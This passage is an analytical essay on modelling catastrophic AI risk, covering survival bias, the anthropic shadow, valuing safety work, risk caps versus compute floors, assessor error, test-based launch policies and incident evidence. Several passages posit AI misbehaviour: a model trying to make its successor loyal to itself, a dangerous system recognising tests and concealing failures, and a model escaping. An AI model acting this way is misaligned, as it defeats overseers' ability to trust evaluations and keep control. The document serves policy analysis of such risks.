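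The treatment in this trial halves every patient's hazard, but it soon looks less effective because it keeps more of the frail patients alive. If the hazards are yearly rates, the average hazard after five years is only 30 percent lower among treated survivors than among untreated ones. Safety work can look weaker than it is for the same reason. If it halved the hazard in both of the possible worlds above, the estimate after ten safe years would be 1.9 percent instead of 2.8 percent, which is less than a third lower. The estimate doesn't halve because ten safe years are weaker evidence of a safe world when safety work has made the dangerous one easier to survive.

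Frailty can even hide a rising hazard. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* explains that laboratory animals with the same genes and living conditions still age differently, and that these differences slow the rise in the group's hazard. Suppose a world is equally likely to face an annual hazard of 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and that either would grow by 5 percent a year. After ten years, each hazard is 65 percent higher, but the average hazard for a world that has survived has fallen from 5 percent to 3.7 percent because survival makes the lower hazard more likely.

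The declining average is still the right forecast of next year's risk. It also gives the right chance of survival over long periods, whereas holding the initial average constant greatly understates it. A constant hazard of 5 percent a year would give the world less than a 1 percent chance of surviving a century. The actual chance in this example is 45 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the hazard was low all along.

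The decline doesn't mean that waiting makes a launch safer. Suppose the hazard comes from running a particular AI, and is again either 10 percent or 0.1 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe in the first ten years of use is 32 percent. It would still be 32 percent if people left the AI switched off for ten years first, since they wouldn't learn which hazard is the true one. Someone who thought the average fell because time passed would expect only 18 percent after that delay.

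The decline is also not a good reason to drop safeguards. After ten safe years, there is still a 27 percent chance that the world is the dangerous one, and that chance accounts for about 97 percent of the remaining hazard. Monitoring that helps only in a dangerous world would still address almost all the risk.

### Whether survival is evidence of safety

These calculations treat ten safe years as evidence of a low hazard. Some researchers doubt that survival counts as evidence when a catastrophe would have left nobody to observe it.

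*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates the problem using a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity a 10 percent chance of survival. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, eruptions would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or 9 percent, would have an eruption in their geological record. A survivor who took that figure for the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

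If eruptions always killed everyone, every surviving civilisation would find no eruptions in its past, whatever the true risk. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to cause human extinction. They call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow. Their paper is mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids, though it lists AI among the human-made ones.

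Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors see fewer disasters than the true rate would produce. But he points out that survival is itself more likely when the rate is low, and argues that the two effects cancel. Let P be the chance of an eruption in each generation and Q the chance of surviving one. The probability that a civilisation gets through n generations and finds k eruptions in its past is

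(number of possible orders) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

The last factor, Q^k, does not depend on P, so it cancels when the survivors compare possible rates. The value of P that best fits their evidence is k/n, the frequency they observe. If they find no eruptions over many generations, they should conclude that eruptions are rare.

Thomas supports this with the case of a Martian who watches Earth through the same generations. The Martian would exist whatever happened on Earth, so the shadow can't distort her estimate. He argues that someone on Earth with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. For the other side, he quotes a 2005 argument by Tegmark and Bostrom that Earth's long survival can't rule out a cosmic neighbourhood in which disasters typically sterilise planets every thousand years, because observers anywhere would find that their own planet had been lucky.

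Thomas's argument is stronger for AI. In one of his examples, a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow a certain diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence about the diet. It would be strong evidence if the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100. Forecasters who write down their probabilities now and check them in ten years are closer to the second case. They can work out in advance that they should put 27 percent on the higher hazard if the decade passes safely.

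Irreversible loss of control might also leave many people alive to notice it. The anthropic shadow does not hide such outcomes, so a record without a takeover is ordinary evidence about how likely they are. Even someone who rejected these arguments and refused to learn from survival would keep next year's risk at 5 percent after ten safe years, which is less than twice the updated figure. After fifty safe years, their estimate would be thirty times the updated figure.

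### Unlikely curves with large stakes

Averages of the hazard are a poor guide to the value of safety work, because some curves leave much more to lose. Under a constant hazard, removing all of this century's risk adds one century to humanity's expected future. If this century's risk is 20 percent and every later century's is 0.1 percent, it adds 200. Someone who puts 90 percent on the first curve and 10 percent on the second should value it at

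0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 200 = 20.9 centuries

About 96 percent of that value comes from the curve they consider unlikely. The table shows how the result depends on their credence in a short peril and on how safe they expect later centuries to be.

| Credence in a short peril | Later risk 1% a century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 centuries | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 3.0 | 21 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 21 | 201 |

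Safety work reaches its largest values only if nearly every danger fades, not just AI. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists neglect of background risk among the errors that inflate estimates of the value of safety work. If other dangers kept the risk at 7 percent per century after people had made AI safe, a 10 percent credence in that future would raise the value of safety work only from 1 century to 1.2 centuries.

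People also disagree about the credence. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that our era is very unlikely to be an especially influential one. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous, and criticises both of his arguments. A credence of one in 10,000 would reduce the 20.9 centuries to 1.02.

However, a sufficiently safe future could make even that credence decisive. If the later risk were one in a million per century, a one in 10,000 chance of reaching such a future would again add about 20 centuries to the value of safety work. However small the credence, a large enough future can outweigh it. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many consider it a reason to distrust the whole method. A government that followed it consistently would give up any finite benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. But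 fanaticism is also hard to reject because, as Wilkinson notes in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, there are seemingly compelling arguments for it.

The objection has little force against a credence of 10 percent, since people insure their homes against fires that are far less likely. It is much stronger against a one in a billion chance that someone has included only because the stakes are enormous.

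A more practical problem is that the unlikely curve also magnifies the harm a policy might do. Suppose a pause would remove all of this century's risk, but might become permanent and prevent whatever would have made later centuries safe. On the curve with a later risk of 0.1 percent, a one in five chance of a permanent pause would cancel the whole benefit. The world would be certain to survive this century, but its chance of a safe future would be 80 percent, the same as without the pause.

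### Fixing the risk or fixing the dates

A government that doesn't know the shape of the curve can still choose whether to limit the risk or make the delay predictable. A cap on monthly risk makes companies slow down for as long as it takes to stay under the cap, so the length of the delay is uncertain. A pause of set length, or a fixed share of computing power for each use, makes the delay predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. Gan compares this to the choice between prices and quantities in economics, where a tax on pollution sets its cost but not its amount, and a quota does the reverse.

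Gan tests both kinds of rule in his 18-month takeoff by varying how productive safety research is. The cap is again 0.0492 a month across three companies, but here the companies meet it by slowing development and moving the freed computing power into safety research. The table compares this cap with a set of compute floors, which limit capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power by reserving 25 percent for safety and the rest for customers. He rescales the hazard so that the risk at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

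| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the cap | Risk under the cap | Delay under the floors | Risk under the floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |
| Zero | no end | certain eventually | 12 months | 80% |

If a foreign rival needs only a year to catch up, the cap cannot be kept once research is half as productive as Gan assumes. The floors never take more than a year, but if safety research achieves nothing, the longer exposure raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. The rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, and most of the delay from that rule comes near the end.

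The cap's entries for zero productivity follow from Gan's formula. Development slows to a stop when the existing systems alone use up the permitted hazard, well before the takeoff is complete. The hazard then stays at 0.0492 a month, which gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in any 14-month period. Gan's cap doesn't make companies withdraw those systems, though a real regulator could.

A monthly cap only weakly limits the total risk. Gan's cap alone guarantees only that the total risk stays below about 77 percent with a delay of a year, 88 percent with 25 months and 97 percent with 52 months. A limit on the cumulative hazard over the whole period would be stronger. A limit of 0.105, for example, would hold the total risk to 10 percent, though companies might again be unable to finish in time.

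The table makes caps look worse than they need to be. Under the cap, the companies in Gan's model do nothing extra for safety until their hazard reaches the limit in month 13, whereas under the floors they devote a quarter of their computing power to safety from the start. Companies that expected the cap to bind could also start early, as they do in his learn-then-replay policy. The comparison also depends on what he holds fixed. If less productive research leaves companies with the same systems and less protection, halving productivity raises the risk at full speed to 93.5 percent. The cap then lowers the risk to 88.1 percent instead of raising it, but causes almost 33 months of delay.

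When each rule is adjusted to use a year of delay, compute floors lower the risk in all ten versions of the scenario, by 15 to 71 points. The effect of the cap ranges from a 74-point fall to a rise of more than 24 points. The floors do harm if safety research achieves nothing, but none of the ten versions assumes this.

A cap doesn't require anyone to predict when the danger will peak. It has no effect while the hazard is low and slows development when the hazard rises, whether that happens in 2028 or 2045. A pause on a fixed date could end years too early. But a cap responds only to the present hazard. In Gan's takeoff, a month of delay helps most at the very start, when the hazard is about a tenth of the cap and the cap therefore has no effect.

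### The case for caps and the trouble with assessors

The AI Futures Project considers a well-run cap the best of its proposals because it deals with risk directly, while limits on computing power deal only with speed. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. Slowing down would help, but the company should take the model out of use until it has a fix, and a cap rewards it for doing so. Companies would also have a reason to agree on AI designs that are ten times less efficient but safer. Under the cap, they could make the next advance if they had a strong case that it was safe.

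The group suggests that outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and that the government use a weighted average of their estimates. The group acknowledges that its example limit of 1 percent a month is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

The policy then depends on how accurate the assessors are. If they underestimate the hazard by a factor of three, three companies that each appear to be at the 1 percent limit have a joint hazard of 9 percent a month. The chance of catastrophe within a year is then 66 percent instead of 30 percent. A year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about whether the assessors are right, because it is only about twice as likely if they are right as if they have made this mistake.

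The AI Futures Project worries that companies would press assessors to call their systems safe, and that few institutions could resist. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A compute rule would be harder to misuse this way because it applies equally to everyone and auditors can check compliance against records. Another worry is that a monthly limit rewards quick reductions in risk and gives companies too little reason to fund alignment research whose benefits will come years later. The group therefore suggests starting with simpler rules and introducing caps once assessors have had time to prepare. Existing outside assessments, such as METR's, don't yet give the numerical risk estimates a cap would need.

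### Rules that change with the evidence

A fixed limit or a fixed date makes little use of what people learn along the way. In one part of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaces the launch date with a policy that depends on test results. He assumes that when AGI becomes available, its launch risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 percent to 99 percent. Safety work then lowers the risk, and developers run a test each time it has fallen by another 20 percent. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment.

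A few tests change the estimated launch risk considerably. The average risk starts at 50 percent and falls to 40 percent by the first test. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent, while a failure raises it to 64 percent. After two passes it is 13 percent, compared with 32 percent from safety work alone. On Bostrom's schedule of safety progress, the second test comes about seven months after AGI is ready.

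The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that this usually delays launch by no more than a year or two, unless the system started out very dangerous. The tests can distinguish a very dangerous system from a tolerable one, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

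His tests assume that a dangerous system can't recognise them and deliberately behave well. Suppose it conceals half of the failures it would otherwise show. A pass on the first test should then lower the estimate from 40 percent to only 34, but developers unaware of the concealment would lower it to 24. Recent models often show signs of recognising tests, so this is a serious weakness in any policy that relies on testing.

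Regulators face a further difficulty because companies know more than they do and gain more from taking risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. People learn about the technology by using it more and by waiting, since some side effects appear only with time, however widely people use it. The firm can't undo its scaling, so moving slowly lets it stop at a lower level if bad news arrives.

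Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may go by each date. The regulator sets the cap by working out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence comes in. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it probably knows something worrying, and since it takes risks more readily than society does, society should welcome its caution. They prove that no other kind of rule, including taxes, gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows privately and however strongly it favours risk.

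They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such rule a regulator would never want to abandon later. That matters for AI because companies have less reason to obey a limit they expect the government to drop. The result also holds if waiting gives society time to make a bad technology safe.

The model has only one firm, so it leaves out the disadvantage of delaying when there is a rival. In the model, a bad technology also does harm period by period, and the regulator can always observe the next period's evidence. An irreversible loss of control over AI would end that process. The limit for AI would therefore have to be based on evidence from tests and minor accidents, and be strict early on, before much of that evidence exists.

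### Evidence that would separate the curves

A record without catastrophes barely distinguishes the four shapes, so smaller incidents are the best source of evidence. A change in their rate is easier to detect when there are many of them. If serious incidents fell from 100 one year to 50 the next while use stayed the same, the chance of a fall that large under a constant rate would be less than one in 10,000. If they fell from four to two, the chance would be about one in three.

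The timing of incidents would help distinguish state risk from step risk. If most incidents happen in the weeks after a model's release, that suggests step risk, while a steady rate for as long as the model is in use suggests state risk.

Following individual models would also show whether their own incident rates are falling when the average falls. If each model's rate stays flat, the average is probably falling because companies are withdrawing their worst models, which is the frailty effect again. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* describes how frailty and a real change in individual risk can produce the same pattern when each patient can suffer the event only once. An AI model can have many minor incidents, so researchers can compare its early record with its later one.

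Researchers need to know whether safety methods keep working on stronger models to tell an endless rise from the first half of a peak. They could take a method developed on one generation of models, apply it unchanged to the next three, and measure how much of its effect remains. Gan considers such measurements essential to any promise that limits both risk and delay. If the methods keep most of their effect and incidents per model fall faster than use grows, a peak becomes more plausible. If each generation needs new methods, the hazard is more likely to keep rising.

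Surviving an incident is also evidence about how deadly such incidents are. A version of the model in *Anthropic Shadow* starts by treating every probability that a disaster is fatal to humanity as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 percent. After four survived disasters, the average falls to 17 percent. But this assumes that the fifth disaster resembles the first four. If a model escapes before it can run its own computers or copy itself reliably, surviving that escape is weak evidence about how deadly an escape by a more capable model would be.
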